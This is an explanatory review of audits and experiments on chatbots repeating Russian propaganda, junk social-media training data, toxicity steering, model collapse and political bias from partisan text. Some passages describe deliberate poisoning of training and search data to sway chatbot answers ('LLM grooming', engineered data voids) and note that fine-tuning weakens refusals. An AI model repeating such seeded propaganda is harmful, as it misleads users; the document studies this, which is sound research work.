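NewsGuard's March 2025 report started the public argument about how often chatbots repeat propaganda. It put the rate at 33% for claims spread by the Pravda network, a figure that appeared in news stories around the world. A few weeks later, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions about such claims to four chatbots and found a rate of only 5%.

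Most later audits used different questions. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) tested whether seven assistants comply with EU sanctions by asking them for content from six banned Russian outlets, including RT and Sputnik. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) summarises the results. The table lists the audits by test date, or by publication date where the test date is unknown.

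| Audit | Date | Systems | Questions | Answers | What the score counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | March 2025 | 10 chatbots | 15 false claims, each with a neutral, a leading and a malign prompt | 450 | Repeating the claim, even with a note of caution | 33.6% repeated it, 48.2% debunked it, 18.2% gave no answer |
| Alyukov and colleagues | April 2025 | 4 chatbots | 13 questions, most of them about obscure claims | 416 | Confirming the claim | 5% confirmed it; 8% cited Pravda |
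| ISD (Maristany de las Casas) | October 2025 | 4 chatbots | 5 topics, each with a neutral, a biased and a malicious question, in 5 languages | 300 | Citing a source tied to the Russian state | 18% |
| Demos (Miller and colleagues) | July 2026 | 5 models | 50 claims from one Russian operation, in 3 languages | About 3,000 | Serving the operation's aim, for example by endorsing its claim | 16.6% served it; 52% refuted the claim |
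| NPR with NewsGuard | July 2026 | 6 chatbots | 15 false claims, each with a neutral and a leading question | 180 | Debunking the claim from the start and throughout | About three-quarters debunked it |
| RSF (The Insider) | June and August 2026 | 7 assistants | Direct requests for content from banned outlets | No rate | Supplying the content | Only Meta AI always refused |
| GDI | October 2026 | 2 models | Contested or false claims without mainstream coverage | 256 | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |

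The Demos figures leave out the 30.9% of answers in which the model discussed a claim without pointing out that its source was under sanctions or illegitimate. These answers neither helped the operation nor refuted the claim.

### Why the rates differ so much

The choice of topics is probably the main reason GDI found a rate of 70% and NPR a rate of about 25%. GDI looked for subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media ignore. NPR used claims that had spread on both websites and social media since December 2025, so fact-checkers had had months to respond to some of them.

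None of the audits used a random sample of real questions, so neither number measures how likely an ordinary user is to see propaganda. Google made this objection to the NPR tests, calling their questions rare. The objection is fair, though Google didn't say how rare the questions are.

Leading questions raise the rate, as the ISD results show. In *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends its use of them on the grounds that people come to chatbots with an agenda and that propagandists use chatbots to produce false stories. Both are real problems, but they differ from a curious user getting a false answer. A malign prompt tests whether a chatbot will help someone who already knows what they want it to write. Because NewsGuard combines all three kinds of prompt into one figure, readers can't tell how much of the 33% affects people who ask in good faith.

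The scoring rules also differ. Claude's answer about Volnoye attributed the capture to Russia's defence ministry, said that all the reports came from Russian state media, and noted that it had found no independent confirmation. GDI counts such an answer as a repetition, although it's close to what a careful reporter would write. Among answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented the claim as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. Multiplying these figures by the repetition rates gives 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of all Mistral's, which is much closer to the other audits' results than the repetition rates of about 70%.

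NewsGuard's rule is similarly strict, since it counts an answer as misinformation if the only sign of doubt is a caveat. An answer NPR got from Meta AI shows why such a rule can make sense. NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in the magazine Le Point, but the magazine had never published one. A pro-Russian network had spread a fake video in the magazine's name. The chatbot did mention that it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph, after many readers would have stopped.

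Counting links to propaganda sites can overstate how often chatbots repeat propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues found 34 answers that cited the Pravda network, but only four used it to support a false claim. Most of the other 30 described the claims as unverified or connected them with disinformation, though about a third treated Pravda as one side in conflicting reports, which gives it more credit than it deserves. Counting links can also miss a site's influence. GDI noticed that Claude sometimes searched the web without citing anything, so the researchers had to read the answers to find out where the claims came from.

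The ISD count includes official Russian sources, such as a foreign ministry report that Gemini cited. A chatbot answering a question about peace talks might reasonably cite the foreign ministry of a country taking part in them. Whether the answer misleads the user depends on what it says about the source, which the 18% figure doesn't measure.

The systems differ as well. Miller describes the five models in the Demos audit as frontier models, but they included GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2, both small and no longer new. The Latvian news site Lasi.lv reports in *Pētījums* that OpenAI replied that it had retired its model, which had been available only to developers and never in ChatGPT. The audit is therefore weak evidence about what ChatGPT's users see, though other companies build products on cheap models.

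Finally, a study can collect thousands of answers but test very few claims. With 15 false claims, one unusually easy or difficult claim can shift the result by almost seven percentage points. Repeating the questions helps with a different source of error, the model's randomness. When GDI asked Mistral the same question about Volnoye eight times, some answers presented the capture as fact, while others said there was no evidence for it.

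These differences make it hard to tell whether chatbots have improved. NewsGuard found that they debunked 48% of false claims in March 2025 and, by the calculation above, 65% that August. In the NPR tests in July 2026, they debunked about 75%, but NPR left out the malign prompts and tested fewer chatbots, and either change could account for the last increase.

### Compared with what?

A failure rate of one in four seems less bad when compared with that of the search engines people would otherwise use. Of the seven audits, only NPR's made this comparison. NPR put the same 30 questions to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, and examined the first page of results.

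The test was lenient towards the search engines. They failed only if every relevant result repeated the falsehood uncritically, so they passed even if the user had to scroll past several bad links to find a sound one. To make the comparison fairer, NPR counted a chatbot's answer as a failure here only if it didn't challenge the false claim at all. The chatbots still failed less often than the search engines.

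The summaries that search engines show above their links did worse than either. They debunked most of the false claims but left more of them unchallenged than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries did best, followed by DuckDuckGo's and then Bing's. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result rests on fewer than 15 answers. Microsoft has since stopped showing summaries for the failed questions that NPR sent it, and Google said some of its answers had changed too. Such corrections help people who ask those questions, but they don't show how the products would handle new hoaxes.

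Chatbots and search engines cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at similar rates. Chatbots' better results therefore probably come from how they use pages, such as comparing sources and identifying claims that have no independent support, rather than from finding better pages.

The summaries also link to sources that don't always support them. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited sources didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Most of the unsupported claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated.

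### Grooming or gaps in coverage?

The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, introduced the term "LLM grooming" in a February 2025 report on the Pravda network. NewsGuard then presented its 33% figure as confirmation that the tactic works. Alyukov and colleagues argue instead that chatbots cite the network's sites because nothing better is available.

There is reasonably good evidence that the network isn't trying to reach human readers. According to figures cited by NewsGuard, one of the network's main English-language sites has about 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for RT's site. The network's Telegram channels have an average of 43 followers. The American Sunlight Project found the sites so unpleasant to use that it doubted they were meant for people. John Mark Dougan, an American who moved to Moscow and makes propaganda there, told a conference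 in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

Dougan's speech reveals an ambition, though NewsGuard doesn't say that he runs the network. Publishing millions of articles that nobody reads could also have a more ordinary purpose. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Russian disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and 3.6 million articles would look impressive to a sponsor.

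The evidence that the network changes chatbots' answers is weaker. Of NewsGuard's 450 answers, 151 repeated a false claim, but only 56 of the 450 linked to a Pravda article with such a claim, so at least 95 of the 151 had no such link. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, which explains some of these cases but could explain most of them only if those two did far worse than the rest. The network republishes stories that also appear elsewhere, so a chatbot could have found them without it. ISD found only two Pravda links in its 300 answers.

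Alyukov and colleagues tested the two explanations more directly. Three of their 13 questions were about well-known falsehoods that major media had debunked. Five came from NewsGuard, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, for instance about biological laboratories in Armenia. They reasoned that if grooming worked, Pravda links should appear in answers to all three kinds of question. But all 34 answers with such links were responses to NewsGuard's questions or the obscure ones.

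This result counts against the idea that the network can overwhelm a well-covered subject by volume, but it is consistent with a campaign that looks for gaps in coverage, which would also produce links on obscure questions. The researchers acknowledge that people can create data voids on purpose, as happened with the Danish pilot.

In their data, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported disinformation, but almost all the Pravda links came from Copilot, which is hard for either side to explain. Most of the false answers must therefore have had a cause other than a visible Pravda source. Gemini may have found the claims on other sites or repeated what the question assumed. The researchers say they can't rule out that some models made up their answers.

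NewsGuard says that replications find lower rates because they come too late. It tests false claims in the month when they are spreading, before reliable pages about them have appeared. Once those pages exist, chatbots start to cite them. Alyukov and colleagues ran their tests on April 22, nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report, which itself debunked some of the claims. But if a few new pages are enough to correct the answers, that supports the view that gaps in coverage are the underlying problem.

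The two explanations are compatible. Gaps in coverage determine which questions are vulnerable, and propagandists can fill existing gaps or open new ones. The disagreement is over whether mass publication adds anything. A handful of pages can be enough to influence a chatbot's answer when little else covers the question, but even millions don't seem to be enough on a well-covered topic. Mass publication might still help if propagandists can't predict which obscure questions people will ask, since 10,000 articles a day will cover a lot of them.

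To settle this, researchers could ask the same questions with and without the network's pages in the search results. GDI did something similar by blocking 191 suspect sites, which didn't clearly change how often Claude agreed with the claims. But it compared only 34 pairs of answers, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

### Do 500,000 tainted answers a month reach people in the EU?

An audit can't show how many people see propaganda in a chatbot's answers, because that also depends on what they ask. In the American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, the group estimates that chatbots give users in the EU at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine every month. It multiplies four quantities:

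visits for news × share about Ukraine × questions per visit × share of answers with Russian influence.

The group estimated the number of visits by multiplying each country's population by the percentage of people there who use chatbots for news, taken from the 2025 Reuters Digital News Report. This assumes that each of these people visits a chatbot for news once a month. Many must do so more often, which makes the estimate too low. But the survey covers only adults who use the internet, so applying its percentages to the whole population makes the estimate somewhat too high.

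The share about Ukraine comes from Google Trends, which shows how popular search terms are relative to one another. The group explains its method with an imaginary world that has only two search topics. If one scores 100 and the other 50, the second accounts for a third of all searches (50 / 150). With real searches, the share depends on which topics are included in the total, and leaving out many of them would make Ukraine look far more popular than it is. People may also ask chatbots about different subjects than they search for on Google.

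The third quantity, the average number of questions per visit, comes from a study of chatbot use in general. The group thinks people ask more questions when the subject is the news, which would again make its estimate too low.

The last step is the weakest, because the group treats the 18% from the ISD audit as the share of answers with Russian influence, when it is the share that cited at least one source tied to the Russian state. Some of those answers may have been accurate or identified the source as Russian. Two-thirds of the ISD questions were biased or malicious. If real users asked only neutral questions, the rate would be 11%, and the estimate would fall to about 308,000. Even this assumes that users ask about the same five topics that ISD chose.

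Dividing the estimate by 18% implies a total of only 2.8 million answers about Ukraine a month in the whole EU. That seems low, since ChatGPT alone had close to 45 million users there, according to Maristany de las Casas. The true number of answers that cite Russian state sources could easily be several times higher than 500,000, though the number that mislead someone could just as easily be much lower.

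The group's figure is better read as a rough guess at how often chatbots in the EU cite Russian state sources when they answer questions about Ukraine. The group calls it a conservative baseline, but that description accounts only for the errors that make the figure too low. AI companies could replace the guesswork by publishing aggregate data on what people ask and which sites the answers cite. Alyukov and colleagues recommend that the companies release data on how people use their chatbots.

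## Does junk social media text make models worse?

Junk posts can make a model worse, at least when the model is small and trains on nothing else after its main training. Mixing in other text removes much of the damage. In one experiment, adding 4chan posts to the pretraining data even made it easier to stop the model from writing toxic text later.

### The "brain rot" experiment

People use the phrase "brain rot" for the mental dullness they blame on too much trivial online content. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether something similar happens to language models. They continued pretraining four finished models on posts from Twitter (now X), then instruction-tuned each one again on example requests and answers. The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 in two sizes (7 billion and 500 million parameters) and Qwen 3 4B.

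The researchers defined junk in two ways. Under the engagement definition, junk meant posts of under 30 tokens with more than 500 interactions, such as likes and reposts. The control posts were over 100 tokens long and had not gone viral. Under the content definition, a GPT model read each post and labelled it junk if it contained things like clickbait, conspiracy theories, spam or boasts about a glamorous life. The control posts were accurate, thoughtful or educational. Each set had about 1.22 million tokens, and the models trained on it three times.

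The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The science test consists of school questions that the model should reason through step by step. In the long-context test, the model has to pick out the most common words in a long text.

| Training data | Science, engagement definition | Long context, engagement definition | Science, content definition | Long context, content definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
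| No tweets (original model) | 77.2 | 91.8 | 77.2 | 91.8 |
| 0% junk | 72.1 | 83.7 | 76.6 | 96.8 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 83.3 | 77.6 | 96.0 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 61.8 | 77.3 | 97.3 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 62.7 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| 100% junk | 57.2 | 52.3 | 67.7 | 68.2 |

Short, popular posts did more harm as their share of the data grew. Shallow content, such as clickbait and conspiracy theories, did almost no harm until it made up all of the data, so a small amount of better text might be enough to offset it.

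These figures come from a revision of October 2026. The first version, whose results are still on the project page *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, had slightly higher scores for the engagement control, 74.9 in science and 84.4 in the long-context test. Some results for mixed data changed far more. On a test of tracking variables through a long text, the model trained on data that was half junk scored 94.1 in the first version and 59.4 in the revision. The overall trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single score.

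The headline numbers also come from the most sensitive of the four models. With engagement junk, the science score fell from 88.0 to 83.5 for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 90.3 to 86.4 for Qwen 3 4B. Qwen 3 lost almost nothing on the long-context test (99.7 to 99.1). It did badly on one test, easier science questions answered without reasoning, where its accuracy fell from 75.0 to 51.7 with pure junk but was 77.2 with 80% junk.

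### Why the models stopped reasoning

Xing and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o-mini, sort Llama's wrong answers on the science test by type of failure. After training on engagement junk, Llama gave no reasoning in 84% of its wrong answers, a failure the researchers call thought-skipping. This was also the most common failure in the other versions of Llama, at over 70% of wrong answers, but those versions made fewer mistakes.

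The model trained on junk may have become less able to reason, or it may only reason less often. It scored 4.6 points lower than the control when both answered science questions directly, and 14.9 points lower on the same questions when they were supposed to reason first. Most of the loss therefore appears only when reasoning steps would have helped, though the 4.6-point drop is too large to ignore.

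The researchers tried to settle this by having the damaged model revise its answers in response to criticism. When it criticised itself, it skipped fewer steps but made more mistakes. After six rounds of criticism from GPT-4o-mini, it skipped steps about as rarely as the original model. The researchers conclude that the damage is more than a bad habit. But GPT-4o-mini also pointed out errors of fact and logic, so this test can't separate the model's own ability from the help it received.

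Other research shows that format alone can make a model stop reasoning. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of data-extraction tasks from the training data of Tülu 3, an open model. Those tasks often ask for a bare "yes" or "no". On the rewritten questions, Tülu 3 used 70% fewer tokens per answer and its performance fell by 14%, while a comparison model's performance hardly changed. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) fine-tuned models on examples that contained no reasoning. One model then gave no valid reasoning on a chemistry test, but it gave valid reasoning in 71% of cases when the training examples included an empty block where the reasoning would have gone.

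Length doesn't fully explain why junk posts make models worse, though a model trained only on 30-token posts might simply learn to be brief, because posts that short have no room for an argument. When Xing and colleagues selected posts by length alone, the science score was 10.0 points lower with short posts than with long ones. It was 16.6 points lower with popular posts than with ignored ones when they selected by popularity alone. Length mattered more for long-context tasks and safety.

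The model isn't given the number of likes a post received, so any effect of popularity must come from features of the text that are associated with it. The short, popular posts were angrier, more insulting and more negative than the control posts, and they referred to their authors more often. The researchers treat these features as possible causes but haven't tested them individually. They did rule out two simpler explanations, that the junk had a less varied vocabulary or more duplicates. Its vocabulary was about as varied as that of the control data, and it had fewer duplicates.

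In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) separated content from style more cleanly. They fine-tuned copies of a 32-billion-parameter model on artificial news articles, forum threads and reports. The sets of texts described the same tasks in the same genres at about the same length, and differed only in the motives of the people in them. In one set, people used chatbots mainly to help others, and in another mainly to exploit them. The model trained on the exploitative set inferred bad intentions behind 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the others. It also scored highest on questionnaires about narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. All versions still did about equally well on ordinary benchmarks.

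So hostile content can change a model's attitudes without making it less capable. In the Twitter experiment, the personality changes may have come partly from the posts' content, and the reasoning loss mostly from their form. This is only a guess, because the posts differed in both content and form, and the texts in *Social Priors* were not junk.

The personality results from Twitter are not very reliable. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on engagement junk, but it also rose to 39.7 after training on the control posts. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.3 after training on the control posts and 1.1 after training on junk.

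### How much of the damage comes from junk?

Further training on any narrow set of texts can damage a finished model, so a fair test must compare junk with other text. In the revised paper, Xing and colleagues also trained Llama on random posts and on C4, a cleaned collection of ordinary web pages. In the table below, the long-context score is an average over 13 tasks. The risk score measures how far the model complies with harmful requests, so lower is better.

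| Text used for continued training | Science | Long context | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long posts that did not go viral | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Ordinary web pages (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Training on ordinary web pages lowered the model's science score by 10.6 points, and training on junk lowered it by 20. About half of the loss from junk would probably have occurred with the same amount of any text, and random tweets did no more harm than web pages. The drop in the long-context score is much more specific to social media, since web pages lowered that score by only 3.6 points, compared with 17.5 for random tweets and 22.9 for junk. About half of all tweets in the collection have 30 tokens or fewer, so training on them gives a model little practice with long texts.

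Safety worsened after training on either junk or high-quality posts. When the researchers defined junk by its content, the risk score rose to 84.4 with junk and to 83.8 with high-quality posts. Earlier research cited in the paper had found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, over ten million times as many as the junk set contains. So little text can have so much influence because it is concentrated at the end of training, as the Chinese state news was in the Llama 2 experiment. The effect also depends on the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the model's weights. When the researchers cut the rate to a tenth, the model trained on pure junk scored 87.6 on the long-context tasks instead of 71.0, though it also learned less from the posts. When they raised the rate tenfold, even the model trained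 on control posts fell to 40.3.

Larger models may not be much more resistant to junk. After training on junk posts, Llama 3 70B lost about 5 points on science questions answered without reasoning, while the 8B model lost 5.9. But the researchers didn't train the 70B model on control posts, so some of its loss may have nothing to do with junk.

Later training on clean data only partly repaired the damage. The researchers gave the damaged Llama either up to 50,000 instruction examples, ten times the usual number, or up to 2.4 million tokens of web pages followed by instruction tuning. Instruction tuning alone worked better. The best repaired models remained 9 points below the original on long-context tasks and 17.3 points below it in science, where junk had lowered the score by 20 points.

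This is evidence that a small repair isn't enough, though Xing and colleagues also take it as evidence of lasting damage. The examples came from Alpaca, a dataset whose answers are mostly short, so they weren't well suited to restoring careful reasoning. A commercial developer's post-training is far larger and often rewards long reasoning directly, and the experiment doesn't show how much damage would survive that.

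There seems to be no independent replication yet, so the best checks on the study are its researchers' own. These support a narrower claim than the title suggests, which is that further training on short, popular tweets is worse for a finished model than training on an equal amount of other text, especially for its handling of long documents. The study doesn't show that social media has made any commercial model less capable, and the researchers say their results shouldn't be extended to other platforms such as Reddit, where posts are often longer.

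### When 4chan posts helped

Developers commonly filter toxic text out of pretraining data, assuming that a model trained without it won't produce any. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained billion-parameter models from scratch on a fixed amount of clean text, about 20 billion tokens of C4, and varied how many posts they added from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. These posts made up between 0% and 25% of the training data.

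As expected, training on more 4chan text made the base models more toxic, but it also made them better at recognising toxic text. A moderate amount slightly improved their general knowledge. The researchers' attempts to suppress toxicity then worked better on the models trained on some 4chan posts. The table compares a model trained only on clean text with one trained on 10% 4chan text. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more toxic output.

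| Method of reducing toxicity | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means changing a model's internal activity while it writes. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in the space of its internal values, so a developer can find the direction that corresponds to toxicity and push the values the other way. The difficulty is that a model has to store more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure this overlap, which they call entanglement, as

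*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*,

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for medical language. Pushing the model one unit away from toxicity would also push it 0.8 units away from medical language, and its answers about health would suffer. With an overlap of 0.1, the side effect would be much smaller.

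The researchers think this happens because a model gives a concept a more distinct direction when it sees the concept more often. They first tested this on a toy model that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. Rare features overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap shrank as the researchers added more examples of them. In the larger models, they checked how well a simple classifier could detect toxic text from the internal values. With 25% 4chan text, the classifier's average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher, but it was especially accurate on more parts of the model. Steering changes only the 30 parts where the classifier is most accurate, so improvement in those parts matters more than the average.

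Steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's prediction error from 2.62 to 3.23, while the clean model's rose less, from 2.60 to 2.88. It is fairer to compare the weakly steered 4chan model with the strongly steered clean model. The 4chan model was less toxic (16.3 against 19.8) and had a lower error (2.65 against 2.88). On a second toxicity test, however, the clean model was less toxic (13.3 against 20.1).

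The model trained on 4chan text also seemed to resist jailbreaks better. With strong steering, an automated attack succeeded against it in 38.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the clean model. The test used only 200 attack prompts, so a gap this size could easily be due to chance.

Steering worked best at about 10% 4chan text. Above that, toxicity under steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's. There is no reason to expect the same percentage to be best for a model a hundred times larger, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find their own. A large corpus may already contain enough abuse for a model to form a clear concept of it. The benefit also depends on what developers do after pretraining, since ordinary fine-tuning removed little of the toxicity. Anyone with a steered model's weights can also switch the steering off, which would leave them with a more toxic model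 than one trained on clean text.

It is unclear whether the finding extends to propaganda. Abuse is usually recognisable from its wording, so it is easy to collect labelled examples and find a direction for it. One-sided but accurate news has no telltale wording, so a developer would struggle to collect the labelled examples needed to find its direction, even if the model formed a distinct concept of it.

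### Why the two results don't conflict

The share of bad text in the training data matters more than the amount, which can't explain why one team found harm and the other a benefit. The 4chan model was trained on roughly 2 billion tokens of toxic posts, well over a thousand times the amount of junk tweets used to train Llama. But those posts made up only a tenth of its data, and at a similar share the tweets did little damage too. With 20% engagement junk, Llama's science score was 0.9 points below the control and its average long-context score was the same.

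When a model sees junk text probably matters too. During pretraining, it sees abuse alongside ordinary prose and can learn to tell them apart. A finished model that is then trained only on tweets has no ordinary prose to compare them with, and each update can overwrite something it learned earlier. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared filtered and unfiltered Common Crawl data and likewise found pretraining "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text.

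The two teams also did different things after training on the bad text. Li and colleagues used methods aimed at toxicity, while Xing and colleagues tried to repair a broad loss of ability with general-purpose data. They measured different things as well. A model can become easier to steer away from insults and still be worse at long documents, but Li and colleagues didn't test long-document performance in their 4chan study.

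For a direct comparison, researchers could swap the two kinds of text, using short, popular tweets as 10% of the pretraining data and continuing to train a finished model on 4chan posts alone. Until someone does this, the evidence suggests that developers should worry less about junk scattered through a huge corpus than about an update that draws heavily on recent social media posts.

### Machine-written filler

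Much of the new filler on the web comes from language models, so newer models partly train on the output of older ones. Researchers worry that repeating this many times leads to model collapse, in which each generation loses some of the variety and accuracy of the one before. Rare information is most at risk. Suppose one in a thousand training documents mentions a particular fact, and a model trained on them mentions it equally often. If that model writes a thousand documents for its successor, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none mentions the fact, in which case a successor trained only on those documents could not learn it.

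In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues repeatedly continued a model's pretraining on machine-written text and found that accuracy dropped consistently when the share of that text was high. Selecting the better texts, as a developer would, reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. The web is a milder case as long as crawls also collect human-written text, which can restore what machine-written pages leave out.

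Developers don't treat all machine-written text as junk, since some have models rewrite web pages before training, as described earlier. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model whose developers used synthetic translations and rewrites but gave them less weight in most of the continued pretraining, and left them out of the highest-quality data, which they saved for the final phase. They could do this because they knew which texts were synthetic, whereas filler from the open web isn't labeled.

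## Do models absorb political bias from social media?

Researchers have shown with small models that training on partisan social media posts can shift a language model's political leaning. It is much less certain that social media explains the left-leaning answers many chatbots give today. Open training corpora contain more left-leaning than right-leaning text overall, and the imbalance is larger in post-training data, but the studies that measured this didn't separate social media from news sites, blogs and other web pages.

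Social media could explain a model's political bias only if enough of it reached the training data and the people who wrote it leaned to one side. That lean would also have to persist through post-training, which has political effects of its own.

### How much social media text reaches a model?

Some platforms sell access to their users' posts. Reddit licensed its content to Google and OpenAI in 2024. Others share an owner with an AI company, as X does with xAI. Posts also reach training data without any agreement when crawlers save news articles and blogs that quote them. The companies don't publish how much text arrives by each route, so figures are available only for open models.

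The main pretraining mix for Olmo 3 has no separate social media source, so any posts in it are mixed in with ordinary web pages. Reddit appears by name only in midtraining, a shorter stage that uses 100 billion tokens of selected text. About 5.9% of that text began as Reddit threads. Ettinger and colleagues picked forums on academic subjects and had GPT-4o-mini turn posts and comments into multiple-choice questions, which probably removed most of the opinion and tone. Other developers use Reddit more directly. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) lists Reddit and the forum Hacker News among the sources for Falcon2, another open model.

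Political text is common across the web. *Olmix* (2026) counts 611 billion tokens about politics in DCLM, a filtered web corpus, compared with 442 billion about entertainment and 393 billion about health. A model can therefore learn plenty about politics without social media posts.

### When users' votes select the text

Social media users can also influence a corpus by voting, even if none of their own words end up in it. When OpenAI built the training corpus for GPT-2 in 2019, it collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and kept only those whose links had earned at least three "karma", Reddit's score for upvotes. This gave OpenAI a cheap way to find pages that people had found worth reading. It also meant that a political article Reddit users disliked had less chance of being included than one they agreed with.

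Developers still use votes in this way. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the training data for Olmo 2 includes questions from the Stack Exchange forums only if they have at least three votes and an accepted answer with at least five votes. Most of these forums cover technical subjects, where people presumably vote for answers that work, so the political effect is likely to be small.

Reddit has a less visible influence on Olmo 3 through its quality classifier. Some of the forum explanations used to train the classifier to recognise good text come from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The developers choose pages for the corpus by ranking each one against others on the same topic, so a political page that resembles a popular Reddit answer may rank above other political pages and be included several times. It isn't obvious that this favours either political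 side.

### Who writes about politics online?

A small group of frequent posters can make online text look much more one-sided than the population. Take an invented platform where 10% of users write 80% of the political posts. These users lean left by 70 to 30, and everyone else is evenly split. The left-leaning share of the text is

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%,

while the left-leaning share of the users is

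0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 50% = 52%.

A model trained on these posts would learn from text that is split 66 to 34, although the population is split 52 to 48. If the frequent posters leaned right instead, the text would lean right by the same amount.

Real platforms can be politically lopsided too. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, analysed 5,376 political and economic debates from Debate.org, a site where two people argue opposite sides of a question. They classified 42.1% of the participants as left, 28.5% as right and only 2.7% as radical right. Other platforms may well lean the other way, so the direction of any bias a model picks up would depend on which platforms its developer used and when.

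### Training on partisan posts

The most direct evidence on social media comes from an experiment with two small, old models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of each model on six sets of text of similar size. Three sets came from Reddit and three from news outlets, with one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one centre set from each source. The Reddit centre set came from non-political forums. The researchers used a classifier to filter out hateful posts to avoid creating hateful models.

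The researchers measured the result with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements. It gives a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) and an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right). The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The most striking change was in RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most of the other shifts were small.

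Training on Reddit posts changed RoBERTa's social score by an average of 1.60 points, compared with 0.64 for news. News changed the economic score more (0.90 against 0.61). Feng and colleagues suspect this is because the topics differ, since arguments on social media tend to be about culture and identity, while newspapers cover the economy. Training on more posts, or for longer, didn't push the model to the extremes.

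The researchers then trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation. The table shows their scores (higher is better). RoBERTa without partisan training scored 88.8 on misinformation.

| Partisan text | Misinformation | Hate speech against Black people | Hate speech against white people | Hate speech against men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 88.6 | 89.9 | 86.2 | 85.6 |
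| Left-leaning Reddit | 87.8 | 89.8 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| Right-leaning news | 86.5 | 88.8 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 86.0 | 88.0 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at detecting hate speech against minorities and right-leaning ones at detecting hate speech against dominant groups. The differences are only a few points, and there are exceptions, such as the model trained on right-leaning Reddit posts, which was the worst of the four at recognising hate speech against men. When detecting misinformation, models were stricter with media of the opposite political leaning. This could matter because a platform might use such a model to moderate content without ever asking it about politics.

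This experiment shows that training on Reddit posts can shift a model's politics, but it probably exaggerates the effect on a commercial chatbot. The models trained on the partisan posts last, with no other text to balance them, which also made junk tweets more harmful in the "brain rot" experiment. They had no post-training afterwards. RoBERTa can't hold a conversation, so the researchers measured its politics by having it fill in the blank in "I ___ with this statement" and comparing the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose".

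Elbouanani and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models, using encyclopedias instead of social media. They fine-tuned some copies of Qwen3 on 52,304 Wikipedia articles and others on articles about the same subjects from Grokipedia, xAI's machine-written encyclopedia. Simulated users with assigned political views then argued with each copy, and other models judged whether the copy accepted their arguments.

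After training on Wikipedia, the 8-billion-parameter model accepted arguments from left-leaning users more often than arguments from right-leaning ones, by 13.1 percentage points. After training on Grokipedia, it favoured right-leaning users by 1.2 points. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the gap was 8.6 points after Wikipedia and 0.1 after Grokipedia. Both sets covered the same subjects, so the difference must come from how the articles were written and what they included. The 8-billion-parameter model already favoured left-leaning users before this training, which suggests a fairly small amount of new text can remove a lean a model acquired earlier.

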